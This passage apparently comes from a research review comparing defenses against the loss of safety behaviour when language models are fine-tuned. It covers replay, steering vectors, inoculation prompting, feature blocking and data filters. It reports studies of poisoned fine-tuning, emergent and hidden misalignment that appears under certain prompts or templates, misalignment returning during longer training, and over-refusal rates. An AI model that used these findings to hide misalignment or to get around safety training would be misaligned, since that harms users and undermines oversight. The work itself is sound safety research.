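Matching logits kept both models near their starting points. This kept Llama's attack success rate low but left Mistral's high, because the original Mistral already complied with about half of the harmful requests. Written answers made both models safer but also increased over-refusal. The increase is hard to see for Llama on OR-Bench because it already refused most of those difficult requests. On XSTest, an easier set, written answers raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9%, while logit matching left it at 4.5%.

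These results help explain why logit matching was enough for Alssum and colleagues. They had just safety-trained their model, so its outputs on harmful requests were worth preserving.

It isn't fully clear why Alssum and colleagues found so much over-refusal with DER. The original model may already have refused too much, or the choice of stored examples may have contributed, since all of them were harmful requests, while 30% of those in the factorial study were harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested the combined method on Mistral with an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, in two task orders. Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, and attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

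Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked for a sign of the difference inside the models. They defined a model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After logit matching, Mistral's refusal direction had barely changed (cosine similarity 0.976). After training on written answers, the similarity was only 0.718, about as low as with no defense (0.737). Yet the attack success rate was 1.0% after training on written answers and 69.6% with no defense. Preserving the original refusal direction therefore doesn't necessarily make a model safer, and a model can still refuse after that direction has changed a lot.

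Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and counted how many refusals disappeared. On Llama, 69% disappeared in the original model and 71% after logit matching, but only 6% after training on written answers. The Llama trained on written answers still refused harmful requests, but its refusals depended very little on this direction. Training on written refusals may have created a partly new mechanism for refusing, although the direction could also have moved to another layer, since they examined only one per model. They used 60 harmful requests, and the difference was much smaller on Mistral, where 19% of refusals disappeared after training on written answers and 32% after logit matching.

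The experiment used only harmless fine-tuning tasks. It shows that replay can do more than preserve old behaviour, but it doesn't show that this extra effect is why replay still works when the training data contain harmful examples.

### Defending a model that had nothing to forget

There is more direct evidence that replay teaches refusals. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built several chat models from the pre-trained Llama-2-7B. One learned from about 7,700 refusals as well as ordinary conversations, and another got no safety data at all. They fine-tuned both on four datasets:

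- "List" contains 100 harmless Alpaca examples, mostly requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy.
- "Pure Bad" contains 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which Qi and colleagues wrote.
- Alpaca contains about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers.
- SAMSum contains about 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

They tested SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA). BEA also mixes in safety examples but starts each one with a secret phrase that the provider can reuse when the model is in service. The table shows the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that drew an unsafe answer, according to the BEAVER-DAM-7B classifier. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 3.3% for the safety-trained model and 63.3% for the other model.

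| Data | Safety-trained: no defense | SafeInstr | BEA | No safety training: no defense | SafeInstr | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 69.7 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 79.0 | 54.7 | 14.0 |
| Pure Bad | 64.0 | 44.3 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 24.7 |
| Alpaca | 32.3 | 21.7 | 3.7 | 55.3 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| SAMSum | 29.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 55.7 | 17.7 | 26.3 |

The model without safety training rarely refused to begin with, so it had little to forget. With either defense, it always ended up safer than it started. Even after fine-tuning on Pure Bad, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 63.3% to 49.0% with SafeInstr and to 24.7% with BEA, so the added examples must have taught it something new.

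Earlier safety training still mattered for the large harmless datasets. With BEA, the safety-trained model gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time after fine-tuning on SAMSum, compared with 26.3% for the model without safety training. On Pure Bad, the two models' unsafe-answer rates were within five percentage points of each other under either defense, so nearly all the remaining protection may have come from the added examples. The 14.0% for BEA on List is strange because the model without safety training did far better than the safety-trained one. Hsiung and colleagues don't discuss this result.

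### Harmless lists were harder to defend against than harmful pairs

In the same experiment, SafeInstr removed 91% of the safety-trained model's unsafe answers after SAMSum but only 31% after Pure Bad. This gap doesn't show that these defenses work better on harmless data, because the two runs aren't comparable. For Alpaca and SAMSum, the safety examples made up 3% of a large dataset with SafeInstr and 1% with BEA, which means at least 160 examples. For List and Pure Bad, they made up 10% of 100, or about ten. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes also differed.

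List and Pure Bad are a fairer comparison because both have 100 examples and were tested with the same training settings and share of safety data. The defenses did worse on List, the harmless dataset. SafeInstr removed 13% of the unsafe answers after List and 31% after Pure Bad, while BEA removed 23% and 57%. If replay worked mainly by countering forgetting, we would expect the defenses to do better on List.

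This comparison is also imperfect, because List may not be a case of forgetting. Hsiung and colleagues classify it as a harmful task because of its effect, although its contents are harmless. They grouped the Alpaca examples by the model's internal representations and drew 100 from a single group of very similar requests. The model might learn from such uniform data to begin a list whatever the user asks, instead of refusing. Hsiung and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to such similar examples.

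They mainly tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples are less similar to the user's data, and found that it often does. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with the SafeInstr defense, the 7B model gave unsafe answers 27.7% of the time if its safety training had used the 5,000 refusals most similar to the later task, and 17.3% if it had used the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Pure Bad without a defense, however, the least similar refusals did slightly worse, at 69.7% compared with 67.0%, so this approach may offer little help when the data directly teach harmful answers.

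### Harmful requests and everyday questions

The experiments on poisoned data mostly measure whether the model learned the behavior shown in the harmful examples. Those examples pair harmful requests with compliance, and the tests use other harmful requests. Tests for emergent misalignment instead use questions unrelated to the training data. The attack success rate after poisoning is therefore more comparable to the narrow score that Kaczér and colleagues measured than to their broad one.

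The two scores can differ widely, as they did for medical advice under a KL penalty. Learning without Forgetting collapsed when 20% of the training data were poisoned, and DER succeeded on poisoned data, but neither result shows whether the method would prevent broad misalignment. DER's stored examples contain only harmful requests, so they don't directly constrain the model's answers to everyday questions.

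The best examples to replay may also depend on which problem the trainer wants to prevent. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples and added 50 safety examples of one kind at a time. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than adding helpful answers to harmless requests, unnecessary refusals, or safe answers that partly complied with a harmful request. But in the emergent misalignment experiments on the larger Qwen model, a selection with many refusals protected less than random examples of good behaviour.

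Pham and colleagues also found that variety helps when safety examples are scarce. With 150 randomly chosen examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 27.4% of the attack prompts in SALAD-Bench, as judged by the MD-Judge classifier. With 150 refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm, the rate was 20.4%. At 1,000 examples, the advantage was less than one percentage point, and the model was refusing more harmless requests. But these categories all describe harmful requests, and a model with a bad disposition can do harm even when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

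OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o suggests that a model can learn to comply with harmful requests without becoming malicious. The poisoned data in these experiments may never have created a broad bad disposition for the defenses to prevent. Neither Alssum and colleagues nor Hsiung and colleagues asked their models the open-ended questions that would reveal one, so success on poisoned data doesn't show that a defense works against one.

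## Do defenses against bad dispositions protect refusals during harmless fine-tuning?

No published experiment seems to test this directly. Researchers have trained models on harmless data with some of these defenses in place, but they measured knowledge or accuracy instead of refusals. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that steering against hallucination restored many lost refusals. But their training data taught the models to hallucinate, so the defense had a bad trait to counteract.

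### What the defenses do when the data teach no bad trait

Preventative steering adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues compute the "evil" vector only from questions on which both the evil and the helpful instructions worked, according to a judge model. The trainer then replaces the activations h at one layer with

h + α · e

where e is the vector and α sets the strength.

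A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose one number measures how strongly a model shows a trait, and the original model is at 0. The training data show the trait at level t, the vector contributes α, and fine-tuning changes the weights so that they contribute w. Minimizing the squared error (w + α − t)² gives

w = t − α

Without the vector, bad data with t = 5 lead to w = 5. With α = 5, w stays at 0, so the trait is absent once the trainer removes the vector. But if the data contain good answers, with t = 0, w becomes −5 because the model learns to cancel the vector, and it ends up further from the trait than it started. If the trait makes no difference to the answers, as one might expect for mathematics problems, training does not change w.

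On harmless data, steering should therefore either do nothing or push the model away from the trait. Neither effect directly protects refusals, so steering would help only if moving the model away from the trait also happened to strengthen them.

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction to be evil in place of the vector. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer with probability 1% under its usual instructions and 60% under the evil ones. The training loss for that answer, −log p, falls from 4.6 to 0.5. The pressure to make the answer more probable is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.40. The model has less to learn, and some of what it learns may apply only when the instruction is present. Telling the model to be evil doesn't make a correct solution to a mathematics problem more probable, so the instruction doesn't reduce the pressure to learn that solution.

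To find the internal features that *BLOCK-EM* penalizes, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice to get a misaligned model. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare its features with the original model's on 44 prompts, and took the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. They then tested whether pushing each feature in the bad direction made the original model misbehave, and whether pushing it the other way repaired the misaligned one. They ranked the most promising features by how much they could change behaviour without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and kept the top 20.

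During later fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · average over answer tokens of [Σ max(0, zₖ − z⁰ₖ)² over the features that rose + Σ max(0, z⁰ₖ − zₖ)² over the features that fell]

Here zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model being trained, and z⁰ₖ is its activity in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the bad direction.

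Because the penalty is one-sided, a feature for malicious advice that stays inactive on mathematics solutions incurs none. Some of the features that fell might support refusals, and protecting those would help. But a feature's activity can't go below zero, so a refusal feature that is already inactive on mathematics solutions can't fall further. The penalty would then do almost nothing to keep refusals from fading.

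A filter for harmful data is the simplest case. A classifier scores every example before training, and the trainer removes those that look harmful. If the classifier flags nothing, training is the same as it would be with no defense, so the attack success rate in the mathematics experiment by Alssum and colleagues would still be 66.0%.

The simple scheme therefore predicts that none of these methods will prevent forgetting. This is true by definition for a content filter on clean data, because the filter has nothing to remove. For the other methods, whether the prediction holds depends on whether the features or directions they act on also affect refusals.

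### Steering against hallucination restored refusals

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy and on data that teach hallucination. They used preventative steering with the matching vector and increased its strength from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering. Attack success is measured on HarmBench, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The last column shows how strongly the steered model still expressed the trait.

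| Model | Trait in the data | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, steered | Trait after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

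Steering against hallucination greatly reduced harmful answers on all three models but reduced hallucination much less. Most of the safety gain came at steering strengths of 1.25 or below, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. StrongREJECT scores, which GPT-4o mini assigned, showed the same downward trend.

The gain was partial and uneven. On XSTest, judged by GPT-4, compliance with unsafe prompts levelled off at about 25% to 30% on Qwen2.5-7B and 37% to 43% on Qwen2.5-14B, even as rates on the other two benchmarks approached zero. On Llama, attack success on HarmBench fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose to 22.0%.

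A general loss of ability doesn't explain these changes. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and the answers stayed as coherent as before.

With the sycophancy vector, the changes were small and varied in direction across benchmarks. On Llama, HarmBench results became slightly worse, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench results improved and StrongREJECT improved from 17% to 5%, while XSTest results became slightly worse. Results for the larger Qwen model, described earlier, were also mixed. Each figure comes from a single run, so changes of a few points could be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering are too large to dismiss as noise.

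These drops count partly against the prediction. A defense designed only to suppress one trait also protected refusals, and it did that better than it suppressed the trait. We therefore can't assume that a persona vector affects only the trait it is named after.

But this isn't a clean test, because the data taught the trait that the vector was meant to counter. The hallucination data apparently weakened refusals too, perhaps because a model that learns to invent answers instead of admitting ignorance also learns not to decline other requests. If so, the vector could have supplied part of that tendency during training, leaving less for the weights to learn. The defense would then have worked by countering a learned disposition, even though the damage appeared as lost refusals.

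It is also unclear how much of the lost safety the steering recovered, because Tang and colleagues didn't run the safety benchmarks on the original models. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. It reports HarmBench attack success rates, judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B, of 9.5% for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Compared with those figures, steering returned the smaller Qwen model to about its original attack success rate and reversed about three-quarters of the increase in Llama's.

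The same comparison suggests that the sycophancy data had barely weakened Llama's refusals, so steering had little to restore there. The larger Qwen model is more informative. After training on the sycophancy data, it answered 48% of harmful requests both with and without steering. This is the closest result to the predicted failure, but it is weak evidence because the steering may have worked poorly. Tang and colleagues chose the layer for this model by scaling up the choice for the 7B model, and the vector left most of the sycophancy in place.

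Another possible explanation is that the vectors overlap with the model's refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added vectors for various traits to finished models. In five of six models, a vector's effect on harmful answers under one kind of attack depended closely on how much it overlapped with the refusal direction.

Preventative steering should have the opposite effect from adding the same vector to a finished model, because the weights learn to compensate for a vector that the trainer later removes. A vector that weakens refusals when added to a finished model could therefore strengthen them when used in training. Hallucination steering would fit this account if its vector opposes refusal. Sycophancy steering fits it less well. Li and colleagues found that sycophancy vectors generally made finished models more compliant,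 so using them in training should have strengthened refusals, but it did so clearly only on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the two groups built their vectors differently, and Li and colleagues didn't study training.

Trainers may be able to separate the two effects. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) removed a refusal-weakening component from their steering vectors and kept most of the intended effect. Removing such a component from the hallucination vector before training would show whether the overlap explains the gain.

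### Harmless training has tested learning, not refusals

Kaczér and colleagues ran the kind of training needed to answer the question but didn't measure refusals. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and GPT-4.1 mini rewarded correct answers and the required format. The table gives the average and standard deviation, over three runs, of accuracy on 100 problems held out from training.

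| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% ± 1.7 |
| No defense | 90.7% ± 2.9 |
| Evil vector, strength 1 | 66.0% ± 10.0 |
| Evil vector, strength 5 | 38.3% ± 10.5 |
| Inoculation prompt | 91.0% ± 4.4 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 87.7% ± 0.5 |
| Replay, 5% safety data | 91.3% ± 3.4 |

Even weak steering prevented the model from improving, and strong steering left it much worse than before. The inoculation prompt did no measurable harm. An appendix passage gives the test size as 1,319 problems instead of 100, but either way the gap between steering and the other methods is far larger than the variation between runs.

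The same vector at the same strength did not prevent Qwen2.5-7B from learning arithmetic or Faroese in ordinary supervised training. This is probably because supervised training provides the correct answers, while in reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself. If the vector disrupts its reasoning, the model produces few correct answers that can be rewarded. Kaczér and colleagues did find that the steered models rarely reached correct answers during training. An instruction to be evil is probably easier to ignore, since being evil doesn't prevent an assistant from adding numbers correctly.

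The collapse also shows that the simple calculation above was too optimistic in one respect. An evil vector does affect how a model solves mathematics problems, so training on harmless mathematics can push the weights to compensate for it. The experiment shows a loss of learning, but it is unknown whether this compensation also changes refusals. A model that solves only 38% of the problems may still refuse harmful requests as reliably as before.

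Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, also looked for side effects of steering when the training data are harmless. According to Tang and colleagues, Chen and Arditi measured whether the model kept its general abilities, but not whether it still refused. Tang and colleagues knew of no earlier study that directly examined how preventative steering with persona vectors affects refusals, and their own experiments used only training data that teach traits.

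The other defenses have the same gap. Neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Dubiński and colleagues report refusal tests after inoculated training on harmless data alone. In *BLOCK-EM*, every fine-tuning domain trains the model to give bad advice or write vulnerable code. The prediction that these defenses do not affect forgetting is therefore plausible but untested.

### Filters made for harmless data

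The evidence on filtering is more direct because researchers have built filters specifically for harmless data. Zhang and colleagues began their DataShield experiments with the idea that ordinary instruction data can make a model more compliant in general. They examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning and found that its activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its tendency to comply had increased. They concluded that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harm but is more willing to help.

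To measure this tendency, they took 100 harmful requests and gave the model a harmful answer and a refusal to each. The average difference in activations between the two sets of answers is the compliance vector v. They used the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart along this vector. Each training example then gets the score

s = (h_new − h_old) · v

where h_new is the average activation over the answer in the training data, and h_old is the same for the answer that the original model would give. To save computing time, they approximated h_old with the activation at the last token of the request. A high score means that learning the new answer would move the model toward compliance.

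They ranked two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, by this score and fine-tuned models on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. They also ranked the data with Llama Guard, an ordinary classifier for harmful content. The table shows attack success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B.

| 1,000 examples used for training | Alpaca | Dolly |
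|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Random | 26.3% | 21.5% |
| Safest according to Llama Guard | 18.8% | 55.3% |
| Riskiest according to Llama Guard | 40.3% | 40.8% |
| Safest according to DataShield | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Riskiest according to DataShield | 47.0% | 84.8% |

Llama Guard, the content classifier, gave some useful guidance on Alpaca. On Dolly, the examples it rated safest did more damage than those it rated riskiest, and both did more than a random selection. Llama Guard also judged the final answers, so it can recognize a harmful reply without being able to predict which harmless examples will lead to one. This supports the prediction for ordinary filters, which have little harmful content to find in harmless data.

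The compliance score worked much better. Training on the examples it rated safest made the model answer fewer harmful requests than the original model did. That could be a real gain in safety, but the attack success rate doesn't measure whether the model also became more reluctant to answer harmless requests.

A company would normally want to remove a few risky examples and keep the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling 10,000 examples from each dataset and removing the 20% with the highest scores. The next table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

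| Data | Filter | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Alpaca | None | 61.8% | 47.5% | 34.5% |
| Alpaca | DataShield | 32.5% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Dolly | None | 80.5% | 80.0% | 59.7% |
| Dolly | DataShield | 47.0% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

Filtering with DataShield removed 58% of the increase on DirectHarm4 for Alpaca and 48% for Dolly. Training on less data doesn't fully explain this, because GradSafe, which filtered out the same number of examples, lowered attack success for Alpaca only to 58.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that DataShield also reduced attack success on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. But several of the Dolly figures for those two models are identical, which suggests a copying error, so the Llama-3.1 results are a safer basis for conclusions.

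These results weaken the prediction because they cast doubt on what counts as harmless data. If general instruction data teach compliance, a filter can target that tendency even though no single example is harmful. This fits the earlier evidence that benign examples can teach a model to stop refusing. DataShield would then succeed for the same reason as a filter for bad medical advice.

The score may not measure only compliance. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions were more likely to weaken safety and tended to have longer answers, so the filter may partly select for answer length or question type. Removing the longest 20% of answers would be a useful comparison.

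The results also may not extend to mathematics. A ranking always has a top 20%, even if every example does the same small amount of damage. If mathematics training weakens refusals simply by changing weights that the model also needs for refusing, training on the remaining 80% of the problems could do nearly as much harm as training on all of them. The damage that remained after filtering Alpaca and Dolly might come from this kind of forgetting, or the filter might have missed some examples that teach compliance.

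### When the defenses fail against bad dispositions

Defenses against bad dispositions also sometimes fail on the problem they were built for. So if one fails to protect refusals during harmless fine-tuning, it may be because the defense is weak rather than because it targets the wrong cause.

*BLOCK-EM* reported strong results after one pass of training. After training on bad financial advice, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to 40% of 29 prompts not used to choose the features, according to two open judge models. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%, and a penalty a hundred times stronger lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Fine-tuning only the layers up to the blocked one worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. Blocking the features found with financial advice also worked in other domains, and it balanced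 safety and task performance better than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or preventative steering.

Misalignment returned during longer training, even with a strong penalty. The researchers considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to work around the block, or the model might have found other features at the same layer that serve the same purpose.

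They found little sign of the first, because the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well. Freezing the later layers didn't stop the relapse, so the model didn't need to change those layers to get around the block. They then copied activations from the original model into the relapsed one while it wrote its answers. Doing this at the blocked layer alone eliminated the misalignment, so the bad signal was already present there. A new search found more features at that layer that could control misalignment. Blocking these along with the original features kept misalignment lower during long training.

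The third explanation therefore has the most support, namely that the bad data kept rewarding bad advice and the model learned another way to represent it. Blocking an incomplete set of features may be enough for a short training run but not for a long one.

Filters that miss some of the bad data leave a small share of bad examples among many good ones, and the resulting model can look safe when it isn't. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when told to write each answer inside a Python template, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment appeared in this format even with 5% insecure code.

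The hidden misalignment that remains after later training on good conversations is much smaller. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python template, about ten times its rate without the template. A rate this low may not matter much in practice.

Inoculation prompting can create hidden misalignment, because the model may learn to misbehave when it sees instructions like the ones used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The trained models also gave misaligned answers under harmless-sounding instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

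In another experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Models trained on these data without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." This worked in nine of them, which almost never called themselves Hitler without special instructions. When the researchers used the training instruction again, the rate was close to 100%.

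The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. The models seem to have responded more to the instruction's form than to its meaning. But this varied greatly between runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked better. With that prompt, the behaviour returned only under very similar instructions. The effect on general misalignment was much smaller. The models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation, 6% with inoculation and no special instructions, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was present.

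Training a model on its own answers may reduce this problem. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that told it to answer wrongly. Repeating the prompt later led to misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself, and in that case related or opposite instructions had no effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited, but Qwen3-32B did not. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

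The same could happen to refusals. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under an inoculation prompt might refuse reliably under its usual instructions but less reliably under instructions that resemble the prompt. A proper test would measure refusals under both kinds of instructions.

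## Which published evaluations test defenses on both kinds of erosion?

So far, the results for harmless data and for bad advice have mostly come from different studies, which used different models, tests and judges. A single study could show whether a defense works against one kind of erosion and fails against the other if it met four criteria:

1. The researchers fine-tune a defended model on harmless data and then measure its safety.
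2. They fine-tune a defended model on data that teach a bad disposition, such as insecure code, and then measure its safety.
3. They use the same defense with the same settings both times.
4. They measure compliance with harmful requests and also unprompted misbehaviour, meaning harm that the user didn't ask for.

A defense's settings have to match across the two tests, because researchers could otherwise tune it separately for each. With a KL penalty of 0.3, Kaczér and colleagues measured no misalignment after training on bad medical advice. In their reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics, a penalty of 0.3 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 78.3%, while a penalty of 0.1 lowered it to 87.7%. Quoting the medical result at 0.3 with the mathematics result at 0.1 would make the penalty look better than it is at either strength. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used models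 of different sizes and different kinds of training.

Evaluations need to measure both compliance with harmful requests and broad misalignment, because a model can comply without being broadly misaligned, and can apparently be broadly misaligned while still refusing.

Results on poisoned data should have a separate column, because a defense that withstands poisoning has been tested against something harder than forgetting, but not necessarily against a bad disposition.

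### Fifteen studies

The comparison covers twelve studies whose defended models appear in earlier sections and three others that looked likely to qualify. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) introduced a toolkit for comparing defenses. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined two defenses against poisoned data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense for models that write code.

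In the table, "requests" means that researchers sent harmful requests to the defended models. "Questions" means that they used ordinary questions or sentence openings, so any misbehaviour was unprompted. "Not reported" means that researchers trained such models, or defined the case, but gave no safety results for it. "None found" means that no such experiment turned up. A dash means that the settings can't be compared because one of the first two results is missing.

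| Study | After harmless data | After data that teach a bad disposition | After poisoned or fully harmful data | Same settings for the first two | Both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Requests | None found | Requests | – | No |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Requests | None found | Requests | – | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Requests | None found | Requests | – | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests | None found | Requests | – | No |
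| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Requests | None found | None found | – | No |
| Pham and colleagues | Requests | None found | None found | – | No |
| *DataShield* | Requests | None found | None found | – | No |
| Akram and colleagues | None found | None found | Requests | – | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Not reported | None found | Requests | – | No |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Not reported | Questions | None found | – | No |
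| Dubiński and colleagues | None found | Questions | None found | – | No |
| *BLOCK-EM* | None found | Questions | None found | – | No |
| Soligo, Turner and colleagues | None found | Questions | None found | – | No |
| Tang and colleagues | None found | Requests, and the trait taught | None found | – | Partly |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Questions, as a control | Questions | None found | Yes | No |

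None of the fifteen studies meets all four criteria, but a study that does may well exist. The comparison is not based on a systematic database search, and it leaves out defenses such as *RefusalGuard* and *SafeMERGE*, whose experiments might fill some of the gaps.

The early-stopping experiments in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* come closest to meeting the first three. But Schreiber and Goldstein used the models trained on secure code only as a baseline for judging those trained on insecure code. If both kinds of code made a model forget some of its safety training, the loss would largely cancel out, so this comparison can't show whether stopping early protects a model from forgetting.

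In the table, only Tang and colleagues measured both refusals and a bad trait in the same defended models. They measured the trait that the training data taught, but not broader misbehaviour.

### Why two studies can't stand in for one

Results from separate papers are a weak substitute for the missing comparison. For example, learning without forgetting and LDIFS both keep a model's activations close to the original's. The first kept refusals almost intact after harmless mathematics training, while the second did almost nothing against emergent misalignment. Together, these results appear to show that this kind of defense works against forgetting but fails against a bad disposition.

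The comparison isn't valid because the two studies used different models, layers, test questions and judges. The LDIFS penalty may also have been too weak.

Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 defenses published within about a year and found that over 60% were each tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense shared.

### Safety tests that were nearly possible

Kaczér and colleagues did train defended models on harmless data. They tried seven defenses, counting three versions of replay separately, on four versions of the arithmetic exercises and on the Faroese questions. This produced 35 defended models, in addition to those from the reinforcement learning experiment. They scored the 35 on whether they had learned the task, to see which defenses interfere with ordinary learning. They don't report whether any of these models still refused harmful requests or behaved well on open-ended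 questions.

They did ask models trained on good answers the open-ended questions, but those models had no defense. Incoherent answers became more common, rising from 1.1% to 10.7% after training on secure code, but misaligned answers remained rare.

Repeating these questions on defended models would therefore reveal little about forgetting, because a defense would have almost nothing to improve. Harmful requests would be a more sensitive test, but only if the harmless training weakens refusals. Nobody knows whether training on arithmetic with redefined signs does this. Training on school mathematics would be more likely to weaken them, since it removed many refusals from the LLaMA model that Alssum and colleagues trained.

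Kaczér and colleagues have published their code, so another group could repeat the harmless training and add a refusal test.

Alssum and colleagues have the opposite gap. They begin with a broad definition of safety, in which a model consistently respects ethical and policy constraints. They then turn this into a narrower formal goal:

L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe)

Here θ_safe stands for the weights after safety training, θ* for the weights after the customer's fine-tuning, and L_safe for the loss on the safety data. The goal is for the model to predict the safe replies in those data as well as it did before fine-tuning. A model could meet this goal and still give dangerous medical advice in reply to innocent questions, because the safety data don't cover such questions.

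They also sent their models harmless requests, but only to count unnecessary refusals. A second judge could have rated those replies for harm, as a first check for unprompted misbehaviour. This check would be limited because the test sets consist of requests that resemble harmful ones, not everyday questions.

Matching the settings can be hard even in studies of harmless and poisoned data, as the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues showed.

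### What SafeTuneBed covers

Hossain and colleagues built SafeTuneBed, a software package that makes defenses easier to compare. It combines datasets, defenses and tests so that researchers can run every defense on every dataset. Seven of the datasets are harmless.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 5,000 |
| AG News | Sorting news articles by topic | 5,000 |
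| GSM8K | Solving school mathematics problems | 5,000 |
| SAMSum | Summarizing conversations | 1,000 |
| SQL generation | Writing database queries | 1,000 |
| Alpaca | Following general instructions | 50,098 |
| Dolly | Answering questions | 14,624 |

Users can add harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails to any of these. In their demonstration, Hossain and colleagues used 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data. They compared ordinary LoRA training with three defenses. Vaccine strengthens the model before the customer's fine-tuning, Lisa acts during it, and SafeLoRA edits the adapter afterwards.

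The package measures general ability with MMLU and with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that GPT-4o mini grades. For safety, it uses harmful requests from AdvBench and from the set Qi and colleagues introduced. GPT-4o mini rates the harm in 150 replies per set from 1 to 5. The attack success rate covers all the requests and counts any reply without a refusal keyword as a successful attack.

SafeTuneBed compares defenses on harmless and poisoned data, but it doesn't test for emergent misalignment. None of its seven standard datasets teaches insecure code or bad advice, and both of its safety tests consist of harmful requests, so its results don't show whether the defenses prevent a model from developing a bad disposition.

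The keyword rule can also misclassify replies. It counts an incoherent reply as a successful attack if the reply contains no refusal phrase, and it can count a reply as safe when an apology is followed by malware. The second error could be common. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful programming examples, and in 83 of its replies to 110 harmful requests, the model began with a refusal and then wrote harmful content. A keyword test could have counted most of these as refusals. The separate GPT-4o mini ratings should catch some such cases, but they cover only a sample of the replies.

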